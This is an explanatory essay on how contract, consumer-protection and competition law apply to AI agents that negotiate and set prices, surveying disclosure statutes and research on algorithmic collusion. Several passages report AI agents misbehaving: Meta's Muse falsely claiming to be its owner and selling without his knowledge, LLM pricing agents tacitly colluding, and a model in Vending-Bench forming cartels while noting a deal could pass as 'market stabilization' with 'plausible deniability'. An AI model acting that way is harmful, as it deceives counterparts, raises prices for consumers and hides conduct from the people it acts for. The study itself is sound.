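The majority's test is hard to apply to today's AI agents. Boonen's program could only follow his instructions, while a language model can detect a Friday deadline, or a missing zero in a price, that its developers never thought about. The trial judge predicted that the law would have to develop for computers with, roughly in his words, a mind of their own. If courts keep looking to the programmer's knowledge, they may find that nobody had the necessary knowledge when a general-purpose agent accepted a mistyped price. A firm that trained its agent to look for such errors could not claim ignorance. Mance's test would treat both cases the same way. Under either test, an agent's written reasoning could become evidence, for instance if it wrote that a $25 price was probably a typing error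 before accepting it.

### Whose knowledge counts?

If a friend had haggled for the man, the law of agency would generally treat what the friend learned as the man's own knowledge. The law is less clear when software does the haggling. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which 49 states have adopted, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 recognise contracts made by "electronic agents". Under the uniform act, such a contract can bind people who never reviewed it. E-SIGN requires that the software's action be legally attributable to the person to be bound. Neither act has a rule on whether what the software learns counts as the knowledge of the person it acts for.

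The uniform act protects people who make errors when dealing with software. If the bicycle seller mistyped a price of $25 and the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she could cancel the sale, provided she reported the error promptly, returned the money and had not benefited from it. This protection would not cover a price she meant to accept.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and explains it in a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The drafters considered adding a rule about state of mind. One suggestion was to infer what a person knew or intended from the system's design and the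 circumstances in which that person put it into operation, but the drafters left the question to judges.

Under an optional article, the other side cannot rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. A customer who talked a shop's AI into giving away a PlayStation, as the Wall Street Journal's reporters did, therefore probably could not insist on keeping it. Matt Robb, whose Muse agent agreed to sell his keyboard, would have had a weaker case against a buyer who thought he was writing to Robb himself.

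The law handles false statements by software more easily than silence. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Under American contract law, a false statement can justify undoing a deal if it was material and the other side reasonably relied on it, even if nobody knew it was false. The rules on silence and mistaken offers depend on knowledge, so the unsettled question of what software "knows" matters much more for them.

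American statutes have recognised contracts between programs for more than 25 years, so Anthropic's remark that legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" is too strong. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent marketplace experiment*, an April 2026 report on Project Deal, quotes the remark. The agents in Project Deal had only a general mandate, and one of them bought its principal a snowboard that he already owned. The report raises the question of whether he had authorised that purchase, which is debatable and which those statutes do not fully answer.

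Firms can settle some of these questions by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. The European Law Institute, for which they are writing the terms, had not approved them as of May. The terms are for contracts between businesses, so they would not help a private seller such as a woman selling her bicycle.

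### Unfair-practice law

Regulators can act against a business that treats thousands of people the same way, even if no customer would sue over a single purchase. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. A half-truth can meet that test, but complete silence usually does not. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission found that a tractor maker's failure to warn farmers adequately about fuel that could erupt from the tank was unfair but not deceptive.

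A practice is unfair under section 5 only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. If a shop's agent estimates the most each customer would pay and charges just below it, the small losses to many people can amount to substantial injury. Customers who do not know about the estimates cannot take precautions against them, but they can still refuse the price or try another shop. The shop could also point to customers who pay less, like the 63% in Dubé and Misra's calculation. The outcome would be uncertain. Customers also cannot sue under section 5 themselves.

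The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits traders from leaving out material information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision. It also prohibits aggressive practices. One factor in judging whether a practice is aggressive is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. An agent that pressed a customer harder after learning of a death in her family could break this rule even if everything it wrote was true. The directive also bans false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time. A professional seller in the EU would therefore risk breaking this ban by using an agent that creates urgency at random, as FishBargain does. Newer statutes add duties to disclose bots and personalised prices.

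None of this applies to the man with the bicycle, who is a private individual. Even a dealer who used agents to buy bicycles from the public would mostly not be covered by the EU directive, because it applies to traders who promote, sell or supply products to consumers.

The mother who sold her $9,000 car for $5,100 to pay for her son's operation has a better chance in court than the bicycle seller, because judges can set aside some contracts as unconscionable. The Singapore Court of Appeal describes a narrow version of this doctrine. Under it, she would have to show that poverty and ignorance, or some other serious infirmity, had acutely affected her ability to protect her interests, and that the buyer had exploited this. The buyer would then have to prove that the deal was fair, and the low price would count against him. But he could reply that he did not know about her situation, because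 only his agent received her messages about the hospital.

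## What do disclosure laws for bots and personalised prices achieve?

Contract law mostly lets a negotiator keep quiet, but some newer laws require businesses to tell people certain things before a sale, whether or not they ask. Suppose a shop's chatbot offers a sofa for $880 to a woman who has already looked at it three times. The shop could tell her any of the following:

- she is writing to an AI;
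- data about her affected the price;
- the shop has concluded from the data that she would pay about $900;
- a visitor it knew nothing about would have paid $800.

If she knows she is writing to an AI, she may be more careful about what she reveals. If she knows her data affected the price, she has a reason to check another shop. Seeing the $900 estimate would let her correct it if it were wrong, for instance if she has only $600. But she would need to see the $800 figure to know that the data had cost her money, and how much. None of the laws below requires the shop to volunteer either figure.

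### Notices about bots

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The notice must come no later than the first interaction. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* lists this among the rules the EU left unchanged when it postponed other parts of the Act in July. The requirement covers ordinary customer-service chatbots, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*, but DAC Beachcroft notes an exception where the use of AI is reasonably obvious.

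The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, not the person using it. If the man's agent wrote to a bicycle seller in Paris, he would not have to tell her that it was an AI, but the agent's developer would probably have to design it so that she found out. The rule does not apply when two agents negotiate with each other, because it protects only humans.

Article 50 also covers emotion recognition, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* points out. A business that uses AI to infer people's emotions or intentions from biometric data has to tell them. It would probably have to notify a supplier if its phone agent listened for relief in the supplier's voice, but it would not have to if an agent inferred relief from the supplier's written messages. The business would not have to reveal what the agent had concluded in either case.

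California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale. Disclosing the bot is a complete defence. An agent that never mentions being an AI probably also complies, as long as it writes nothing false about the deal.

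Meta's Muse agent falsely told a buyer "Yep, I'm here!" This would be a stronger case under California's bot disclosure law if it had happened there, but still a difficult one. The law defines a bot as an online account that software runs almost entirely, and Muse was writing from its owner's personal account. It would also be hard to show that the owner meant to mislead anyone, since he did not know about the sale.

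### Notices about prices

Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required traders who sell at a distance to tell consumers if automated decision-making has personalised the price. One sentence is enough, and the trader does not have to say which data it used or whether the price went up. EU data protection law lets people request the data a company holds about them, probably including an estimate like the $900, but a shopper will ask only if she already suspects something.

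New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. Anyone who advertises or publishes a price that an algorithm set using a New York consumer's personal data must add the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". According to Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge*, personal data includes anything that could reasonably be linked to a particular person or device. A shopper's messages to a haggling chatbot could therefore count as personal data, although the law's drafters seem to have had posted prices in mind.

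The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued to stop the law, arguing that it violates retailers' freedom of speech. Stempel reported for Reuters in October 2025 that Judge Jed Rakoff had dismissed the case. The federation appealed, and the New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026), filed in February, defends the law. American courts are lenient towards laws that make businesses state plain, uncontroversial facts. Washington Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) calls the notice "large and ominous" and argues that Rakoff applied the wrong standard and that New York never showed any public harm. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, filed a brief supporting the state. The appeal court's decision will also matter for Connecticut's blunter notice, because Connecticut is in the same federal circuit.

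From July 2027, some businesses in Connecticut will have to write "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". No other notice of this kind will tell a customer whether her data raised or lowered the price. The requirement covers online sales by businesses other than retailers and delivery services. Those two groups are banned from personalising prices, with exceptions for discounts, loyalty schemes and differences in cost. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* explains that a business does not need the notice if the price is discounted or is a "bona fide market price".

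Other states have moved from notices to bans. Since October 2026, Maryland has barred large food shops and delivery services from using personal data to charge an individual more for most groceries. New Jersey's ban, which starts in August 2027, also covers lower prices, with exceptions for some discounts, and extends to household goods such as cleaning products and pet food. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) notes that New Jersey's law is the first of these to let customers sue, but says it is unclear how a court would calculate their loss. Customers would have to show what the price would otherwise have been, which the notices don't disclose.

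California nearly passed a ban on surveillance pricing, but the bill missed a midnight deadline on the last day of the session, according to Gizmodo's *California's Surveillance Pricing Bill Misses Deadline to Advance to Gov. Newsom's Desk*. New York's legislature passed a ban in June that would go well beyond the current notice requirement. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to act on it, according to Wilson Sonsini.

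### The federal study and what followed

In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 5–0 to demand information from companies that help others set prices (Alston & Bird, 2026), and it published preliminary findings in January 2025. *FTC proposal would require retailers to be transparent about personalized pricing* (Durbin, 2026) reports that grocers, clothing companies and others were using such firms to tailor online prices to shoppers' locations, their browsing histories and how long they left items in their carts. The findings describe what the tools can do but give little idea of how much more anyone paid.

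In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, a shop identifies a customer as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on her first page of search results. She may pay more as a result, but each thermometer costs her the same as it costs everyone else. The shop would probably not have to give her a notice about personalised prices, because it has personalised only the order of the list.

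The FTC asked for comments on possible new rules in April 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026), and in August it published its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). Under the proposal, if consumers reasonably expect that a price does not depend on their personal data, a business that personalises it should disclose that it does so, on what basis, and with what types of data. The FTC thinks that failing to disclose this probably breaks the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

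It would probably be enough for a shop to tell a customer that her price reflects her estimated willingness to pay, based on her past purchases there. Calling the price "specially selected" would not be enough. She would learn more from the fuller explanation than from the New York notice, because she would know what kind of estimate the shop had made, though not the amount. A shop could also get into trouble for letting her believe that a price increase based on her income was a loyalty discount.

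The FTC's proposed enforcement policy statement on personalized pricing would not be binding, and the agency would still have to prove a violation in each case. DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026) reports an extension of the comment period, which closed on 25 September. MediaPost's *FTC Personalized Pricing Disclosure Too Vague, Ad Industry Says* (2026) reports that advertising groups complained the proposal "will create confusion and uncertainty".

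| | That it is an AI | That data shaped the price | What the seller inferred | How the price would otherwise differ | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, unless obvious | No | No | No | August 2026 |
| California bot law | Only to avoid deception | No | No | No | July 2019 |
| EU Consumer Rights Directive | No | Yes | No | No | May 2022 |
| New York | No | Yes | No | No | November 2025 |
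| Connecticut | No | Yes | No | Only that it rose | July 2027 |
| FTC proposal | No | Yes, with types of data | The kind of estimate, not the amount | No, but no false discounts | Not binding |

### Who gets no notice, or gets it too late

The price notices are for consumers buying from businesses, so neither the woman selling her bicycle nor a small supplier negotiating with Walmart's software gets one. In the EU, both might learn that they were dealing with an AI, but nothing more.

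Even a consumer may not get a notice if she haggles. The FTC accepts that personalised pricing is a long-established norm in some markets. Gilman (2026), in *Fine Print for Every Price*, takes this to mean markets where people commonly negotiate, such as car lots and home sales. The proposal does not settle whether a shop's haggling chatbot belongs with them. The shop could argue that it does, but a customer could reply that she expected the price to depend on how well she bargained, not on how often she had looked at the product.

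The pricing notices also come late. A shopper gets New York's notice together with the price, and the EU directive requires its notice only before she is bound by the contract. By then the software has already used her data, and although she can still refuse the offer, she cannot take back what she revealed. The AI Act's notice comes early enough for her to be careful about what she says, but it does not indicate that the chatbot might be estimating what she would pay.

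### How people react to a bot label

In the best-known experiment on bot labels, Luo, Tong and colleagues (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company in Asia to receive a sales call from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as well as the company's skilled salespeople when customers did not know it was a bot. When it identified itself at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers thought the identified bot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

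The effect may be smaller today because chatbots are more familiar, but it has not disappeared. In Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining experiment, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less than those labelled as human.

A large drop in sales does not show that a label protects people. Customers in the study by Luo and colleagues turned down an offer because a bot was making it, not because they had learned anything about how the company had set the terms. Any who would have benefited from the offer lost out.

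A label could even make someone like the bicycle seller bargain less hard, if she trusts an algorithm's price as much as Shen and Jin's participants did.

### Do people notice a price notice?

There is less evidence on price notices, and it is discouraging. In 2021 the OECD published a laboratory experiment, *The effects of online disclosure about personalised pricing on consumers*. The notices had only limited effects on people's ability to recognise and understand personalised pricing, and the experiment could not confirm that they changed what people bought.

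People may respond more when they can see how their own behaviour affects the price. In *Bargaining with Algorithms*, Porat offered participants a $10 gift card over several rounds, and an algorithm set the price using their earlier purchase decisions. Porat argues that this kind of pricing lets consumers bargain with the algorithm. Someone who wants the card can turn down an early price to get a lower one later, much as Acquisti and Varian's aware customers do. But in a real shop, the customer would also need to know that the algorithm responds to refusals, and New York's notice would not tell her that.

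Surveys suggest that many people would like a choice about data-based pricing, which none of these notices gives them. In Talker Research's *Surveillance pricing*, 48% of Americans said they would be more likely to use a shop that let them opt out, even if they missed some discounts, while 42% said it would make no difference. The survey measured only what people say they would do.

### Can people do anything about it?

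The main objection to notices is that they tell people a seller is using their data without giving them any way to stop it. The FTC replies that informed customers can use private browsing or a virtual private network (which hides a user's location), choose another shop, or not buy. The FTC's examples show that how realistic these options are depends on the customer.

A ride-hailing company might charge a passenger more because she has no competitor's app on her phone. If a notice told her this, she could install one. A retailer might charge more on its website to people who are standing in one of its shops. If they were told, they could wait until they got home to buy. Truth in Advertising's *With Personalized Pricing, Disclosure Is a Start, But Not a Finish Line* (2026) argues that disclosure alone is sometimes not enough. Its example is a ride-hailing company that charges more for a trip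 to a hospital because its data suggest that the passenger's life is in danger. That passenger can't change the reason for the higher price, and she has no time to compare prices. The FTC has declined to say whether such a price could be unfair even when the company discloses it.

For ordinary purchases, a notice can make personalised pricing unprofitable even if most customers ignore it. In Dubé and Misra's field test, personalised prices earned ZipRecruiter about 10% more than a single price. If a notice had driven away one in eleven of the customers who would otherwise have paid at each price, almost all of that gain would have disappeared. In Acquisti and Varian's example, where customers return, tracking stops being profitable once about one in seven of them understands it.

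These thresholds are low, but they matter only if enough customers read the notice, understand it and have a better alternative. If every competitor posts the same notice, a shopper gains little by leaving. A larger gain from personalising also raises the threshold. With the 19% gain that Dubé and Misra estimated for uncapped prices, a company would have to lose about one in six paying customers before it would do better by dropping personalised prices.

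Haggling makes the conditions harder to meet. Even if a notice told the bicycle seller about the estimate, an agent that could make a credible final offer of $205 could still buy the bicycle at that price if she had no other bidder.

### Compared with what?

Many of the customers who see a notice may be better off with personalised prices, as Dubé and Misra estimate most of ZipRecruiter's would have been. Gilman cites a study of a European ride-hailing platform by Buchholz and colleagues, in which 62.5% of passengers were better off with personalised prices than with uniform ones, although passengers as a group lost slightly. The New York notice is the same for customers who gain and customers who lose, so a customer who leaves after seeing it may well be giving up a good price.

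Connecticut's notice avoids this by applying only to increases, but an increase needs a clear baseline. Suppose ZipRecruiter had quoted a customer $200, about twice its old price of $99 but well below the best single price of $327. Whether her data raised or lowered the price depends on which of those the law uses as the baseline. A business could also set a high list price and give every customer a different "discount" from it, offering the smallest discounts to those who would pay the most. For this reason, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Price is Right* (2026) recommends that personalised discounts start from real baseline prices.

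Gilman also disputes the FTC's claim that personalised pricing could bring the same benefits if companies disclosed it. The objection has some force. In the earlier posted-price example, a buyer who would pay only $20 gets the item because the seller can tell her apart from someone who would pay $80. If the $80 buyer learns from a notice how to pass for a $20 buyer, the seller may go back to charging everyone $50, which is more than the $20 buyer will pay. The $80 buyer would save $30, and the $20 buyer would lose nothing because she was already paying her limit. Disclosure would help buyers as a group in this example, but fewer of them could buy.

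Notices can matter even if shoppers never read them, because journalists, regulators and competitors do. Without notices, outsiders have to do much more work to discover that prices differ. At the end of 2025, Consumer Reports and two other groups found that shoppers on the grocery app Instacart saw different prices for the same items in the same shop at the same time, with gaps of up to 23%. Instacart then paused the practice, according to Truth in Advertising. A company that fears upsetting its customers, as ZipRecruiter's managers did, might charge everyone the same price rather than print "increased using your personal data" next to it. A private buyer who will never deal with the seller again has much less to fear if the seller finds out.

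## Can pricing agents collude against buyers?

Competition can protect a buyer whose limit is exposed, even if she doesn't know it is. Suppose two shops sell the same sofa, each pays $500 for it, and both know that a customer would pay up to $900. If one offers it to her for $880, the other can win the sale by offering it for $870, and so on until the price is close to $500. Knowing her limit is of little use to either shop as long as the other competes for the sale.

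Shops usually differ a little. Suppose a buyer would pay $900 at the first shop but only $840 at the second, which is further away. The second shop can sell for as little as $500, which would leave her $340 better off. The first shop has to offer her the same gain, so it can charge her about $560. That price depends on how much she prefers the first shop, and hardly at all on the $900 she would be willing to pay there.

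In 1988, the economists Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives showed how far competition can protect buyers. In a simple version of their model, two shops stand at opposite ends of a street, customers live evenly spread between them, and those at either end would pay $200 extra to use the nearer shop. If each shop has to charge everyone the same price, both charge $700. If both know where each customer lives, customers at the ends still pay $700, those in the middle pay $500, and the average is $600. Nobody pays more, and the shops' profits fall by half. Each shop personalises its prices anyway, because it would do even worse if only its rival did.

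The buyer needs more than one offer for this to work, and the bicycle seller had only one bidder. The rivals also have to compete, but some of the AI agents in the auctions by Erdogan and colleagues demanded more once they knew everyone's exact limits. If both sofa shops hold out for $890, the customer is as exposed as with a single seller. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so.

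### How two algorithms learn to charge more

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market until their behaviour settled. Each algorithm sets the price for one firm, which sells a single product that costs $1 to make. Customers choose between the two products or buy nothing. At the competitive price of about $1.47, each firm earns $22.29 per period from 100 potential customers. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.92 and earn $33.75 from each.

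At $1.92, each firm can raise its profit for one period by undercutting the other. A firm that drops to $1.66 earns about $41 that period, while the other firm's profit falls to about $20. But if both firms then return to competitive prices for even one period, the firm that cut first gains about $7 and then loses about $11. High prices can therefore last if each firm expects the other to respond to a cut.

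The algorithms had to discover this by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a score for every action in every situation. Each algorithm could choose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 scores, each of which estimates the profit from charging a certain price now and choosing well afterwards. After each period, the algorithm updates the score of the price it has just charged:

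new score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit this period + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

Suppose both firms charged $1.92 last period, and the algorithm's score for cutting to $1.66 is 650. The algorithm tries the cut and earns $41. But the other firm has usually responded to such cuts by cutting its own price, so the best score in the new situation is only 600. The formula therefore lowers the score for the cut to about 644, even though the cut earned more that period than staying at $1.92 would have.

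At first, the algorithms picked prices at random. In the main experiment, they still did so about two thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, but only about 2% of the time after a million. The rest of the time, they charged the price with the highest score. They could not communicate, and they had no instructions to collude or information about how the market worked.

Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index:

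Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

Here π is a firm's average profit once the algorithms have settled, π_N is the competitive profit and π_M is the monopoly profit. The index is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits. It averaged 0.85 over 1,000 sessions, which corresponds to about $32 per period in this market. Changing how fast the algorithms learned and how much they experimented gave averages between 0.70 and 0.90. The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four.

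High profits do not prove collusion, because the algorithms might not have learned that cutting prices would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and observed how the other responded. When both had been charging $1.78, the other algorithm dropped its price to about $1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Both then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases this punishment ended after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the firm that made it 3% to 4% of its long-run profit.

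The algorithms also priced much more competitively when punishment could not work. When they gave little weight to future profits, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding prices to the 15 available levels. The index was also low when the algorithms had no memory of past prices.

These algorithms could see every price their rival had charged. If two sofa shops make private offers to the same customer, neither sees the other drop its price to $850, so neither knows when to retaliate. Haggling and personalised prices might therefore make collusion harder, but imperfect information does not always prevent it. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites a later study by the same team that found similar behaviour when firms chose quantities and demand varied at random. There is little evidence on whether agents can collude over offers that only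 one buyer sees.

### Collusion or incomplete learning?

Some critics think the high prices come from the way Q-learning works. The algorithm updates only the score of the price it charged. If it earned little from charging $1.58 early on, when its rival was still choosing prices at random, it may rarely try $1.58 again. The low score then remains even if that price would now be profitable. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* cites simulations by Asker and colleagues that trace collusive behaviour to this feature. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), algorithms that also calculate what their other prices would have earned end up pricing competitively.

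Calvano and colleagues measured how much profit their algorithms were missing. In about half of the sessions, neither algorithm could have earned more by changing its strategy, and the average loss from imperfect choices was only 0.2%. The algorithms were therefore losing little to mistakes by the end. Asker and colleagues' criticism applies better to how the algorithms got there. An algorithm that gives up on price cuts too early can end up at a high price that both firms then have good reason to keep.

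High prices do not require punishment. *Learning to Charge More* describes Q-learning firms that lock in high prices in a way that a test like the forced price cut can miss. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025), proved that near-monopoly prices can arise when one firm uses a common kind of learning algorithm and the other picks the most profitable fixed pattern of prices against it. A fixed pattern cannot punish the other firm, because it does not react to what that firm does. A regulator who looks only for threats would miss this case, even though customers pay the same high price as they would if there were threats.

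There are also doubts about whether this would happen in a real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that collusion disappeared when the algorithms experimented enough and broke down when researchers moved trained algorithms to a new market. It also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), an earlier review, describes a faster-learning algorithm that exploited a Q-learning one instead of colluding with it. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained algorithms with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

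The algorithms also learned slowly, typically needing hundreds of thousands of periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) gives the example of petrol stations that change their prices about once an hour, for which a million periods would take 114 years. The same paper shows that more advanced algorithms can learn to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

### Language models need no training period

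A shop can now have a language model set its prices without training it first. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two such agents in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was also an AI.

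Fish and colleagues used two versions of the instructions that differed by a few lines. In the profit version, they repeated that the agent should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the undercutting version, they reminded it that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran each version 21 times with GPT-4 in late 2023 and early 2024.

Both versions led to prices above the competitive $1.47. With the undercutting version, the average price was $1.69 and each firm earned $28.62, which is 0.55 on Calvano and colleagues' index. With the profit version, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Yet a shop owner could easily write either version without thinking about competitors. When asked, agents with the profit version also correctly said that lower prices sell more, so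 the lower prices under the undercutting version did not come from new knowledge.

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. In their notes, 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned price wars were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. Replacing its plans with a sentence about undercutting lowered its price by about 4 cents.

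Fish and colleagues tried to weaken the effect by telling the agents, in the undercutting version of the prompt, that earlier profits are better than later ones. In theory, firms that care less about the future have less reason to fear retaliation. But the average price barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often.

Newer models still charge high prices in this market. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the profit version 21 times with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was $27.19. That profit is 0.43 on the index, lower than GPT-4's result but well above zero. A follow-up study by the same group found that Claude and Gemini models also tend to charge high prices, to varying degrees.

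*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most such experiments pair identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms use different models, instructions and data. Fish and colleagues did pair an agent using the profit version with one using the undercutting version. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the undercutting agent earned more, so a firm that compares results could switch to that version. That would lower prices somewhat, but two undercutting agents still kept about half of the extra profit available from collusion.

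Buyers' agents can end up holding prices down in a similar way. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Competition should push bids up to the item's full value, and they came close when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often. When the instructions stressed that lower bids cost less, each agent averaged a profit of 11.5% of the item's value. Two agents bidding for the bicycle might not compete very hard either, so a second bidder might protect its seller less than she would expect.

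A shopper's own agent may not protect her from sellers either. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites work by Affonso on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers each learn, without any agreement, to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents, and consumers lose money as a result.

### Price agreements by email

Fish and colleagues' agents could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by the AI testing company Andon Labs, competing models can also email, trade with and pay each other. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model wrote that its "pricing coordination" had worked.

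Later models differed in their willingness to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that in five Arena runs, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed price collusion. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, this gap could be due to chance (p is about 0.10). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, and a larger share of them concerned coordination.

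In one run, Fable 5 first called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later it considered a price agreement with a competitor and reasoned that the agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

The agreements did not always last. In a summer test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Cartels commonly have this weakness because each member earns more by undercutting the others. Undercutting can bring prices back down for customers.

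Real shop agents may behave better than the agents in these tests. Fable 5 often justified its conduct by noting that the customers were simulated. In one version of the Arena, the instructions included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to *Andon Labs*, a profile of the company. But real owners might also pressure an agent heavily to make money, and few would read every email it sends.

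### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public database, so competitors can follow each other's prices almost immediately.

Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), compared fuel stations' profit margins before and after they adopted algorithmic pricing software. No list of adopters existed, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station set its prices, such as more frequent changes or faster reactions to rivals. Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, stations without nearby competitors should have gained too.

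In the 2020 version of the study, margins in areas with exactly two stations did not change when one station adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. On a margin of 8 cents per litre, that is a little over 2 cents. The average increase for all stations with nearby competitors was 9%. In two-station areas, the increase began only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which would fit algorithms that gradually learn not to undercut each other.

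Assad and colleagues could not examine the software. It may have learned to punish price cuts, as Calvano and colleagues' algorithms did, or it may have followed a simple rule such as matching a nearby station's prices. Because stations chose whether and when to adopt the software, the study estimated its effect using how widely each station's brand was adopting it, which depends less on local conditions. The results are good evidence that pricing software weakened competition in this market, but not that it did so through Q-learning or punishment.

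### When rivals share their software

Competing sellers' algorithms do not have to learn about each other if one company's software already has both sellers' data. RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it nonpublic information about their rents and leases, and that it used this information to train and run the software (Common Dreams quotes the complaint). The software also had features that limited rent decreases, and RealPage hosted meetings where competing property managers shared sensitive information, according to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

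Suppose a landlord has 12 empty flats and is thinking of cutting the rent from $2,000 to $1,900 before the building across the street does. If both buildings use the same pricing software, and it has data showing that the other building is nearly full and its landlord has no reason to cut, it can recommend holding at $2,000. A tenant would bargain harder if she knew about the 12 empty flats, but she has no access to the shared data, so it helps only the landlords.

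Rent-pricing software can also benefit tenants. Fisher (2025) mentions evidence that it makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn. In theory, better forecasts might also encourage cartel members to undercut each other when they expect high demand.

RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025, and RealPage did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Rico, 2025). According to Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement*, the software may not use competitors' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old. RealPage also may not survey landlords for private information or report rents for any area smaller than a state, and it must accept a monitor for three years. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) reported the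 court's approval in May.

Old data would not reveal the 12 empty flats. But the software can still track advertised rents, and one critic told Common Dreams that "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, an analysis by the law firm Taft, concludes that landlords can mostly carry on as before.

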